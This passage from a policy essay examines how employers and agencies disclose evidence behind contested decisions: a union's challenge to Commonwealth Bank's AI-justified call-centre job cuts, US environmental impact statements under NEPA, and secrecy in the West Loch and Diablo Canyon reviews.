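where N is the number of calls customers would make anyway, B is the number the bot deals with, R is the number of repeat calls from people it failed to help, and t is the average time that staff spend on a call. A figure of 2,000 fewer calls looks like an estimate of B. The bot could also raise R, by sending people away without an answer, and it could raise t. If it takes the simple queries and leaves the complex ones to people, as the bank intended, the average remaining call will probably be longer.

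Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week was accurate, it looks doubtful as a reason for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week per person, or nine a day. In a standard 38-hour week, it allows about 51 minutes per call, which is very long for a bank's enquiries line. Some of the jobs may have been part-time or involved other work, and the bank may have had other reasons for the cuts. Still, anyone who knew both numbers could have asked about this in July.

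The staff's evidence also had weaknesses. Overtime can rise because colleagues are ill or on leave, and people on one shift don't see the whole queue. Australia's tax year ends on 30 June, so calls to a bank might rise in July regardless of the bot. Employees also couldn't have known whether the increase would last, which is what management misjudged, by the union's account. The bank itself had less than two months of experience with the bot when it briefed the union.

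The bank could have settled most of this before announcing anything, using records that a call centre ordinarily keeps:

| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Weekly calls for at least a year before the launch, and every week since | Whether demand was falling, rising or following the season |
| Calls the bot completed alone, and calls it transferred to staff | How much work the bot was removing |
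| Repeat calls from the same customer within a few days | How many "completed" calls had not solved the problem |
| Average length of the calls that staff answered | Whether the remaining work was getting harder |
| Overtime, and hours that team leaders spent on the phones | Whether the bank was already short of people |

None of these records would have revealed how the model worked or who the customers were. The bank would also have had to share its staffing forecast, since the past figures alone could not show how many people it would need in six months. Employees could then have checked the forecast against what they knew, for instance that a new type of query was producing many long calls.

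### How far the staff's success goes

The bank may have changed its mind for reasons other than the union's evidence. The case was in the news, and another hearing was due on 25 August. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* notes that the reversal coincided with a government economic roundtable, where discussion had turned to AI regulation. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had a seat at the roundtable, as the union had pointed out in July. The bank could also easily afford to end the dispute by keeping 45 jobs, though it might have fought harder over 4,500. Chalmers (2025), in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts*, reports that it had just made a record annual cash profit of A$10.25 billion.

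The reports of overtime probably determined what the bank could say in its defence. It had to either show that calls had fallen or give way, and the Commission could have pressed it on the point. Without the reports, the union would have been asking the bank to keep people it said it no longer needed. The union went on collecting members' accounts of how automation and offshoring were affecting their workloads, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

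The case was a late and narrow challenge to an AI deployment, though. The bot had been running for weeks before the dispute, and the bank reversed its decision about the jobs, not the bot. The union wanted to save jobs and, unlike the French works councils, did not need to get the tool suspended. Callers also had to deal with the bot but had no part in the process, even though their repeat calls would have been some of the best evidence of whether it worked.

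The employees also had a union that could gather their reports and bring a case. It represents roughly 22,000 people, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Only 13.1 per cent of Australian workers belonged to any union in August 2024. A call-centre worker without a union might notice the same overtime and have nobody to report it to.

The challenge depended on the bank naming AI as the reason for the job cuts. Information Age reported that at about the same time, the telecoms company Telstra announced more than 500 job cuts and said they did not result from its growing use of AI. If a company attributes cuts to general restructuring, employees have no claim about AI performance to test. A rule that required employers to disclose evidence only when they cite AI would encourage them to give other reasons.

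### Further cuts and proposed rules in 2026

*Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports about 120 further job cuts at Commonwealth Bank after an earlier round of about 300, with automation directly affecting six positions at its subsidiary Bankwest. In February the bank had announced a A$90 million retraining programme. Comyn said its goal was "transparency and opportunity", and Commonwealth Bank (2026) describes a portal that shows employees which other jobs would suit their skills. The portal may well help employees whose jobs are being cut, but it wouldn't help them question whether the cuts are necessary.

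Unions want the duty to consult to start earlier. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025) lists their proposals, which include consultation before final decisions, a right to challenge AI implementation and, in some situations, a veto. The council, which represents mining companies, accuses the ACTU of using AI as a pretext to undo the existing rules. The federal government's position is between the two. According to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*, the workplace relations minister, Amanda Rishworth, outlined plans for guardrails in 2026 that did not include a union veto.

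*Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told a parliamentary committee in November that there was still little meaningful consultation. Four days after that report, the prime minister announced that planned AI Standards legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* notes that on the same day the airline Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while speeding up its use of AI.

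The effect on employers will depend on whether the new standards include specific rules on consultation. Amanda Junkeer, a partner at the law firm Gadens, said in AHRI's *How could Australia's new national AI framework impact employers?* that "major change" can already include technology. She thinks an express duty to consult about AI would involve employees and unions when employers first planned the change. At Commonwealth Bank, that would have meant talking to staff before June 2025, when there were no calls to count yet. A duty to consult early would therefore work best with a second round of consultation after the tool had produced results and before the employer cut jobs because of them.

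A narrower disclosure rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to the law firm HFW, amendments to privacy law will require organisations that use computer programs to make decisions affecting individuals to explain in their privacy policies how those programs use personal information. The rule would have done little for the bank's staff, because managers decided to cut the 45 jobs and the missing information was about the number of calls.

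## What a US environmental impact statement must tell the public

Staff at Commonwealth Bank had to test management's claim against their own overtime because no rule made the bank publish its call records. US federal agencies have had a much wider duty to publish since 1970, when President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before an agency builds, funds or permits a project that may significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement setting out the project's effects and the alternatives to it. By 2012, 191 of the 193 UN members had a similar law or had signed a related international agreement (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022, *Toward NEPA performance*). Some governments have since adapted the model to algorithms.

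NEPA gives nobody a veto. It gives people a document to argue with and, if the document is inadequate, a way into court. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office that advises the president, supplied the details in regulations that applied across the government. The council withdrew them in 2025, but nearly everything researchers know about the law's effects comes from the years when they applied. Under those regulations, a full review went as follows:

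1. The agency decided whether the project needed a full statement. It could exempt routine types of action, or write a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if it found no significant effects.
2. It announced that it would prepare a statement, and asked the public and other government bodies which issues and alternatives it should study. Agencies call this scoping.
3. It published a draft.
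4. Anyone could comment, usually for 45 days. The agency also had to seek out the views of other agencies, affected tribes and people with an interest in the project.
5. It published a final statement with its replies, including a discussion of any responsible opposing view that the draft had not covered properly.
6. After a further wait, typically 30 days, it issued a record of decision, which gave its choice, its reasons and the steps it would take to limit the harm.
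7. Opponents could sue. A judge could set aside the approval and send the agency back to do the work properly, but could not choose a different option for it.

### What each part lets people dispute

In 1978, Methow Recreation applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service circulated a draft environmental impact statement in 1982 and released the final version in 1984, with almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. The US Supreme Court's opinion in the resulting case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), describes the statement in enough detail to show how an opponent could use each part of it.

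A statement explains a project's purpose and the need for it. The wording matters because the agency only has to study alternatives that would serve that purpose. The Forest Service wanted to evaluate the potential for skiing at a site the developers called Early Winters, so every development it compared was a ski area on the same mountain. Anyone who thought a ski area would do less damage on another mountain had to dispute the purpose first. When the Department of the Interior revised its procedures, commenters complained that agencies would consider the applicant's goals when defining the purpose, and so rule out good alternatives. The department replied in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that officials must consider those goals but need not adopt them.

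The alternatives let people argue for another option as well as against the proposal. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time, and recommended the second largest, for 8,200. An opponent could argue for a smaller resort by asking whether room for a few thousand more skiers justified the extra smoke and lost deer.

The lowest level was the no-action alternative, the option of not going ahead. Haringey council showed residents no equivalent when it consulted them on its tax scheme. In the Methow Valley, the Forest Service expected air quality to fall below state standards even without a resort, because of more cars, fireplaces and wood stoves on private land. The worst effects would come during severe inversions, when warm air above the valley traps smoke near the ground. Each larger resort would add to the smoke. This was awkward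 for both supporters and opponents, because the resort would worsen the pollution but not cause all of it.

Since a change Congress made in 2023, an agency that describes the no-action alternative must include any environmental harm from not going ahead, such as the extra gas that power stations would burn if the agency rejected a wind farm. The requirement is fair, but it also gives the agency another argument for its own proposal.

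Local people can check the description of existing conditions better than any other part of the statement. The valley was a winter range and migration route for the state's largest migratory deer herd, and the Washington Department of Game put the number of mule deer in the area at more than 30,000. An error in a figure like that would affect every forecast based on it.

The section on effects lets people challenge the agency's forecasts and ask about anything it missed. The Forest Service considered 75 species besides the endangered and sensitive ones. It expected 31 to decline within a decade and 24 to increase, and predicted that pine martens and nesting goshawks would disappear from the development area. It also expected the loss of a pair of spotted owls and their young. The regulations also required it to consider effects beyond the mountain, including the homes and businesses that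 skiers would bring to the valley.

Finally, a statement discusses mitigation, meaning ways to avoid, reduce or make up for the harm. The Forest Service suggested that the county limit wood stoves, rezone land along the deer's migration routes and control loose dogs. The Forest Service itself could restrict traffic on some roads on the mountain during the fawning season. It called its proposals conceptual and said details would follow. Readers could therefore ask who had promised to carry out each measure and what would happen if nobody did.

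### The deer in the Methow Valley

The Forest Service and the state disagreed most about the deer. The Service thought that the ski hill would have only a minor effect, although it would take up 5 to 10 per cent of the summer range, but that building on private land would noticeably reduce the herd, perhaps by 15 per cent. In its reply to the draft, the state's Department of Game wrote that the herd could shrink by more than half. The Service summarised this view in the final statement, so a reader could see both estimates and that they were in doubt mainly because nobody knew how much of the valley people would build on.

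The department also converted its estimate into dollars. Hunters had killed 3,247 deer in the valley in 1981, and had spent an average of $1,980 for each deer killed in the state the year before, which comes to about $6.4 million. If half the herd were lost and hunting fell in proportion, Washington businesses would lose over $3 million a year. Because the department showed its working, anyone could redo the calculation with the Forest Service's 15 per cent, which gives just under $1 million.

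In July 1984 the regional forester decided to issue a permit and told his staff to find ways to limit the harm. Four organisations appealed within the Forest Service, lost, and went to court. A magistrate found the statement adequate, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It held that the Forest Service could not call the effect on the deer minor by relying on protective measures that nobody had yet developed, and that NEPA required the Forest Service to develop them before granting the permit.

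The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 1 May 1989. NEPA requires agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental consequences. They must have detailed information about the significant effects, consider it carefully and make it public. They may then decide that other benefits matter more. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the entire mule deer herd to be lost, because NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones.

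Justice Stevens based this on the text of the law, which declares broad environmental goals but obliges agencies only to follow a procedure. Congress had used other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, to protect things regardless of an agency's judgment. He still expected the procedure to influence decisions, because an agency that has to describe a harm before it commits itself is less likely to overlook it, and publication lets commenters put pressure on the agency. Publication also warns other public bodies in time for them to act. The county and the state had the power to control building in the valley, and Stevens thought it made no sense to stop the Forest Service from acting until they had decided what to do.

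*Robertson* is less satisfying on mitigation. An agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, since damage is less serious if a little money can repair it than if a large sum would only reduce it. But the agency doesn't have to adopt a plan or get assurances from others who would have to carry it out. It can therefore make a project look less harmful by listing measures that nobody has agreed to take. The Ninth Circuit had recognized this problem, and after the decision it was largely up to commenters to point it out.

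The opponents lost in court, but the developers never built the ski area. Even with the permit, construction would have needed a master plan, more environmental analysis and another approval. The long review may have helped the opponents more than any of their arguments about the statement.

### When the agency does not know

The Ninth Circuit had also told the Forest Service to write a worst-case analysis if it could not make a reasoned estimate of the effect on the deer. The 1978 regulations had required such an analysis, with some indication of how likely the worst case was, whenever relevant information was unavailable or too expensive to obtain. For a proposed oil port, an agency might have to describe a tanker losing its entire cargo.

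Agencies disliked the time and expense of worst case analysis. A better objection was that the analysis had no natural end, because anyone could make the scenario worse by adding another misfortune. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council replaced the requirement in 1986. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court held that NEPA itself had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reason to change its rule.

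The new rule still made agencies deal with missing information. If they needed it to make a reasoned choice between the alternatives, and the cost was not exorbitant, they had to obtain it. If they couldn't, the statement had to include:

- an admission that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
- an explanation of why it mattered;
- a summary of the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
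- the agency's own evaluation of the effects, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule also required an agency to treat a catastrophe as reasonably foreseeable, even if its probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and not based on pure conjecture. For the deer, the Forest Service had to admit that nobody could predict how much private land people would develop, and set out the evidence behind the competing estimates. It did not have to consider a scenario in which the valley lost all its deer.

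Five weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of crude oil. The law review article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony. The 1986 rule would probably have covered a spill like that, because tankers had run aground before and analysts could estimate how often this happened. The rule is less useful for unprecedented dangers, because the evidence may be too thin to count as credible, which lets the agency omit them as conjecture. A worst-case analysis would have forced the agency to mention such dangers, along with many others that weren't worth including.

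### Do comments change the statement?

Agencies have carried out almost 33,000 full reviews since NEPA became law, but researchers know little about their effect. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, tested whether public comments alter what agencies write about. They found 47 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of them.

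The researchers trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven subjects: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, scenery, society and culture, and climate change. Most of the training sentences came from federal impact statements. To teach the network to recognize irrelevant sentences, they added Wikipedia pages on beer, *Star Trek* and the basketball player LeBron James. They calculated each subject's share of the classified sentences in the draft, the comments and the final statement. If agencies were taking the comments into account, the final statement should have given more space than the draft to the subjects the public wrote about most.

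Commenters often had different priorities from those in the draft, but each subject's share hardly changed between the draft and final versions, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This method measures how much attention a statement gives each topic, so it cannot detect a changed conclusion. If the Forest Service had accepted the state's estimate and changed 15 per cent to 50 per cent, the share of sentences about wildlife would have stayed the same. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they noticed no major reversals in the documents they coded by hand. They also counted only the main text, and agencies usually put their replies to comments in an appendix. Twenty-seven projects from one state with its own demanding review law are also a weak basis for generalising. But earlier research by Eckerd, which they cite, supports their findings.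 Eckerd found that agencies gave more than half of all comments only minimal acknowledgement, and that organised groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply.

Emerson and colleagues contrast two other studies that reached different conclusions. Ginger and Mohai (1993) examined several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the reviews had little effect on agency decisions. Ruple and Capone (2016) examined 16 statements on oil and gas and found that the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and final versions. The findings may differ because Congress made the final decision on wilderness areas, while the oil and gas agencies could change their own plans. Ruple and Capone's sample is small, but they measured predicted harm, which matters more to the neighbours of a gas field than the number of sentences a statement devotes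 to each subject.

Emerson and colleagues complain that critics have treated speed as almost the only measure of a review's success. They want researchers to judge both the process, such as how well the agency used science and involved the public, and the result, including the quality of the option it chose and whether it can account for the choice.

The government has measured the speed of these reviews better than anything else about them. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported that statements completed from 2010 to 2018 had taken an average of 4.5 years from announcement to decision. The median was 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six. Final statements averaged about 660 pages. The time figures do not show how much of the delay NEPA caused, because a project can also stall while its sponsor looks for money, redesigns it or waits for other permits.

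Long statements burden the public as well as developers. The median draft in the California sample was 475 pages, so a resident with 45 days to comment would have had to read more than ten pages a day, or about 50 a day for the longest draft. In 2023 Congress limited statements to two years of preparation and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. The statement on the ski resort would have met the page limit.

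### Changes before the draft

Defenders of NEPA argue that comparing drafts with final statements misses most of the law's effect. By the time a draft appears, the agency has already heard from other public bodies and from residents during scoping, and its staff know from experience which plans will cause trouble. A developer may abandon a planned road through fawning grounds before anyone outside the agency hears of it. Ulibarri and colleagues take this explanation seriously, and cite research by Hansen and colleagues in which the working group that prepared the statement influenced the final decision, but the statement itself had little influence.

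Agencies can also avoid a full statement by adding protective measures until a project's remaining effects are no longer significant. Such projects may improve a good deal, but researchers have no draft and final statements to compare.

The threat of a lawsuit gives agencies and developers a reason to make such changes early. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), written for companies that need federal permits, advises them to consider public involvement even where the new rules don't require it. Comments reveal likely objections, and a good record of them helps defend the project in court. The advice is fairly strong evidence, because the law firm has no obvious reason to recommend consultation its clients don't need.

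The defence is plausible but difficult to test, since agencies publish little about scoping. It also suggests that the formal comment period matters less. Ulibarri and colleagues describe statements in which the agency had considered ten or more options during scoping, but the draft compared only the proposal, a small variation on it and no action. If agencies make the real choice that early, they will mostly hear from organisations they already know. A resident who first learns of the project from the draft can still object, but the agency may already have dropped the option she would have preferred.

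### What remains in 2026

Opponents now have less chance of winning a lawsuit. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway that would connect oil producers in Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. An appeals court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approved the line, for not considering the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, they held that NEPA did not require the Board to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. They also held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases.

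That deference covers an agency's decision about how far to study indirect effects. In the Methow Valley, most of the smoke and loss of deer would have come from private building away from the ski slopes. An agency that left out such effects today would have a much better chance of defending its statement. The Court added that a project need not lose its approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused approval with fuller information.

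Three of the eight justices agreed with the result but gave their own reasons. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the standard for reviewing agencies, modified it or created a new one. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) argues that the Court treats NEPA as a second-class law that judges should enforce only grudgingly.

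The government-wide regulations had ceased to apply a few weeks earlier. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue them, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. It withdrew the regulations and invited comments. According to its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the council received about 108,000 submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters from organised campaigns. The withdrawal took effect 15 days after the comment period closed, and the council made it final without changes in January 2026. Since its reason was a lack of legal authority, arguments about the value of the regulations were unlikely to change its mind.

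The rule on missing information and low-probability catastrophes ended along with the other rules, and agencies began to write their own procedures. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the procedures issued in mid-2025 generally made publishing a draft optional, limited opportunities to comment and barred agencies from doing new research to complete a review. The 1986 rule had sometimes required such research.

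The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the federal government's land, finalized its procedures in February 2026. NEPA still requires the department's bureaus to invite comments when they announce a statement. WilmerHale reads the procedures as not requiring bureaus to ask for comments or circulate a draft after that, though they may, and some have. Applicants can now write the full statement for their own project, under the department's standards. Companies can also pay for a faster review, which must produce the statement within a year of the announcement. Freedom of information law governs the public's access to the statement and lets agencies withhold some information, including classified facts.

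At the announcement, people can suggest alternatives and raise concerns, but the agency has not yet published any forecasts. The Washington Department of Game gave its estimate for the deer in reply to a draft, so the Forest Service had to address it in the final statement. If a bureau did only the minimum required today, the state would first see the forecast in the final statement and would have no formal opportunity to correct it.

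Congress may change NEPA again. Farber (2026) writes in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the law has been dramatically weakened over the past three years and that reformers still want to go further. In November 2026 Congress was considering a permitting package, which Dillen (2026) opposes on behalf of the environmental law organisation Earthjustice in *Ezra Klein is Wrong about the Permitting Bill*. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that Senate legislation would send more challenges to energy projects straight to the appeals courts, though lawyers doubt this would always speed up the cases.

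## Environmental review when the facts are secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency withhold classified parts of an environmental impact statement, so the agency may have to study a danger without telling nearby residents about it. Residents challenged how agencies handled such secrets at a naval weapons storage site in Hawaii and a spent nuclear fuel storage site in California. The California residents learned more than those in Hawaii, but they did not get the information they most wanted.

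### Nuclear weapons at West Loch

In the 1970s the US Navy decided to move ammunition to West Loch, on Oahu, Hawaii, and to build 48 earth-covered magazines to store it. The site was a mile from the final approach to a major runway at Honolulu's international airport. In 1975 the Navy wrote an environmental assessment that covered only conventional weapons. It found no significant effects, so it did not prepare a full environmental impact statement. The Navy later agreed in court that the magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but its regulations forbade it to say whether they did.

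Local people and environmental groups sued in March 1978, seeking a statement on the risk of a nuclear accident, how much the airport increased that risk, what an accident would do to Hawaii, and the effects of constant low-level radiation from the weapons. That year the Navy wrote a general study of nuclear weapons storage, which named no site and found no hazard. According to Judge Merrill (1980), in *Catholic Action of Hawaii/Peace Education Project v. Brown*, the study did not discuss a nuclear explosion caused by sabotage or by an aircraft crashing into a weapons store.

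NEPA requires agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Catholic Action of Hawaii Peace Education Project v. Brown* (1979), the trial judge thought the Navy had done so, because a full statement would have conflicted with secrecy law. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and, in an opinion by Merrill, told the Navy to prepare a partly hypothetical statement. The Navy would assume, without conceding, that it was going to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, and work out the consequences for a range of options. Everyone already knew that the magazines could hold such weapons, so the statement would reveal nothing about the Navy's plans. The actual number and type would stay secret, and the Navy could give them to its Secretary in a classified annex, as its own regulations allowed.

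Merrill also wanted the Navy to publish for a political reason. Judges are reluctant to second-guess an informed official, but voters don't have to be, and they couldn't respond to an unpopular decision if the agency could hide it.

His solution would keep the secret only if the Navy wrote such a statement for every store that could hold nuclear weapons, because writing them only for the stores it meant to use would reveal where the weapons were going.

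The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 1 December 1981. Justice Rehnquist's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) calls the hypothetical statement "a creature of judicial cloth, not legislative cloth". He reasoned as follows:

1. Congress wanted agencies to consider the environment when they make decisions, and to show the public that they have done so. An agency may have to do the first even when it cannot do the second.
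2. Congress made publication subject to FOIA. Virtually all information about storing nuclear weapons was classified, so the Navy could withhold it.
3. FOIA covers documents that an agency has or must write. It does not make an agency write new ones for the public. If the Navy could withhold a real statement, nobody could compel it to produce a hypothetical one.
4. An agency must write a statement when it proposes an action. The capacity of the magazines showed only that the Navy had contemplated storing nuclear weapons there, and it could not say whether it had proposed to.

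The Navy therefore still had to consider the environmental consequences if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, but it did not have to publish its assessment. Defense Department regulations could fairly be read as requiring a full statement for internal use. But the Court held that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny" because a trial would expose the secret. The residents could not find out whether a statement existed, let alone whether it considered the runway.

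Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated the Navy's duties. He read NEPA as always requiring an impact statement for a classified project with significant effects, and considered the statement especially important in such cases because the public could not take part in the decision. He also thought the Navy had to release any unclassified information it could separate from the classified material. At West Loch, that might have included how many aircraft passed near the magazines and how often such aircraft crash.

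The majority opinion has had more influence on later cases. In 1982 a federal court in California applied it to another naval weapons store, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982). The majority opinion rests on the text of NEPA itself, so it doesn't depend on the government-wide regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025.

### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

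The California project was public from the start. In December 2001 the energy company PG&E asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon power plant, in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. PG&E expected to run out of storage space in 2006, after which its two reactors would have had to shut down. A local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a local citizen wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC refused on legal grounds and granted the licence in 2004.

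In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Thomas, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected all four of the Commission's reasons for not reviewing the environmental effects of an attack. The Commission had called an attack too remote to count as an effect of the licence, even though it was conducting a "top to bottom" review of its security against that threat. It had said that nobody could quantify the risk, but it could study likely methods of attack and the resulting releases without a precise probability, and already did so for other purposes. It had also accused the residents of demanding a worst-case analysis, which agencies no longer had to write. Thomas replied that they wanted the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one.

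The NRC's remaining reason was that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. Thomas read *Weinberger* as allowing an agency to modify its procedures to protect secrets, but not to skip the assessment. He added that secrecy might prevent the NRC from sharing information with residents, but it did not justify refusing to hear from them.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, disagreed that NEPA required such a study. The state wanted the NRC to consider an aircraft attack before it renewed the licence of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant for 20 years. Judge Roth (2009), in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found no "reasonably close causal relationship" between the renewal and the effects of an attack. She also ruled against the state because the NRC had already concluded that an attack would do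 no more damage than a severe accident, and New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts disagreed. The Supreme Court had declined in 2007 to review the Ninth Circuit's ruling, so the NRC's duty depended on where a plant was. The Third Circuit relied partly on an earlier Supreme Court case in which an agency had no authority to prevent the effect in dispute. That comparison seems weak for a new fuel store, because the NRC can refuse the licence. But in *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about which effects to study, so residents would probably now find the Ninth Circuit's position harder to defend.

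### What the NRC published and withheld

The NRC's staff published a draft of a revised assessment in May 2007, gave the public about a month to comment, and published the final version in August. NRC's *Supplement to the Environmental Assessment and Final Finding of No Significant Impact* (2007) puts the radiation dose to the nearest resident at less than 5 rem, the annual limit for US nuclear workers, even after the most severe attack the staff considered plausible. PG&E's experts said a dose of that size would raise a person's risk of cancer by about 0.2 per cent, when about 20 per cent of people die of cancer anyway.

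The document names two kinds of attack, a large aircraft crash like those of 11 September 2001 and a ground assault. It describes how the staff screened possible attacks using intelligence and police information, and how the casks shield the fuel with 30 inches of concrete. It omits the details of the attacks, the amount of radioactive material that would escape and the studies supporting both. After commenters complained about missing sources, the staff listed some of the secret studies by title, including one on a large aircraft hitting a field of casks.

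A simplified formula shows why the omissions mattered:

D = Q × w × k

Here D is the dose at the nearest home, Q is the amount of material that escapes in a form wind can carry, w is the share of it that reaches the home, and k is the dose each unit gives someone there. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2008), the commissioners' final decision, explains much of the reasoning behind w and k. The home was about 1.5 miles away, a standard computer model calculated how the plume would spread, and the staff assumed four days of exposure to contaminated ground. The residents could dispute all of this, and they argued that the model did not suit the local terrain. The commissioners replied that the residents had offered little more than an assertion.

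The size of the release, Q, was secret, but a resident could still do a rough check with the published figures. The staff had calculated the 5 rem limit using generic weather, and said that local weather would reduce the dose by a factor of 10 to 100. The release would therefore have to be more than ten times as large as the staff assumed before the dose reached 5 rem. The resident couldn't tell whether the staff had underestimated the release by that much.

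The residents' expert described an attack that would set fire to the fuel and its metal cladding inside a cask and contaminate a wide area. The residents suspected from the low dose that the staff had ignored this possibility. The staff said that they knew about the scenario and that it did not change their conclusion.

The staff also argued that the residents' suspicion was "factually unsupported" because the facts about the attacks were secret. This is a poor argument, since the residents lacked those facts only because the staff had withheld them. The staff's better argument was that the commissioners should not treat a claim as undisputed merely because nobody could answer it in public.

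The commissioners ordered the staff to release redacted versions of the documents and to name the FOIA exemption behind each deletion, so that the residents could challenge the deletions. They also read the secret material on the choice of attacks and found the choice reasonable. No one could confirm that West Loch received this much scrutiny, but the commissioners were checking the work of the agency they run.

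### The request for a closed hearing

Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing with protected access to the secret studies, but the commissioners refused. They had shared classified information with opponents in a few earlier cases, including a 1981 case about the Diablo Canyon reactors. They said those cases were different because they concerned the Atomic Energy Act's security requirements, and nobody was now disputing that the store met them. They thought the risk of a leak outweighed any benefit, even under a protective order. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented, warning against a "false choice" between protecting sensitive information and complying with NEPA.

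The same three appeal judges who had ruled for the residents in 2006 ruled against them in February 2011. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2011) explained that NEPA does not require a hearing, and that *Weinberger* does not distinguish between the general public and the parties to a case. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a hearing but does not specify what it must include, so the NRC could decide. The residents had not contested the NRC's use of the FOIA exemptions, so the judges assumed it had withheld the documents properly.

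Thomas accepted that the NRC might have procedures for such a hearing, and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the necessary security clearances. The refusal looks hardest to justify here, because if the government had cleared both of them, it had already decided that it could trust them with some secrets. The NRC also argued that a hearing would be impracticable because there was no limit to the attacks people could imagine. The judges questioned this, since the NRC already had ways of narrowing the issues, but they upheld the refusal because of secrecy.

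The judges relied on the staff's assurance of having considered the fire. The group's lawyer told the judges that the group had no interest in a new study of land contamination unless the NRC also considered more attacks. That was sensible, because repeating the calculation with the same secret release would have produced much the same answer.

### Four ways to handle the secret

An agency could publish its full environmental assessment, publish an edited version, keep it all secret, or let representatives with security clearance read what the public cannot. A resident's ability to contest the project depends a good deal on which option the agency chooses.

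| Arrangement | What a resident can challenge | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication, as for an ordinary project | The dangers considered, the figures, the method and the conclusion | That the agency reported its data honestly |
| A public version with deletions, as at Diablo Canyon | The published assumptions, the harms left out and the legal basis for each deletion; she can also submit a scenario of her own | The choice of attacks, the size of the release, and that staff properly considered her scenario |
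| An internal assessment only, as *Weinberger* allows | Very little under NEPA, though she can campaign using public facts such as the distance to a runway | That an assessment exists, that it is sound and that officials used it |
| Access for cleared representatives, which the NRC refused | Through her lawyer and expert, the secret evidence they are allowed to see | Their judgement, because they cannot tell her all their reasons |

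Publishing some of this material in full would be reckless, because a study of which attacks breach a cask would help an attacker choose one. But an edited version can disclose more than the NRC's did. The NRC could have used Merrill's idea and published the dose for a series of assumed releases, such as 1, 5 and 20 per cent of a cask's contents, without saying which attacks would cause them. Residents could then have seen how bad a fire might be and argued about whether the store was worth that risk. Under *Weinberger*, a court cannot use NEPA to order an agency to write such a document, but the ruling does not stop an agency from writing one voluntarily.

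With an edited version, the rules of the review also stay public. Residents near Diablo Canyon could read the NRC's environmental regulations and hold the agency to them. Nobody can do that with the US framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models, because it is unpublished.

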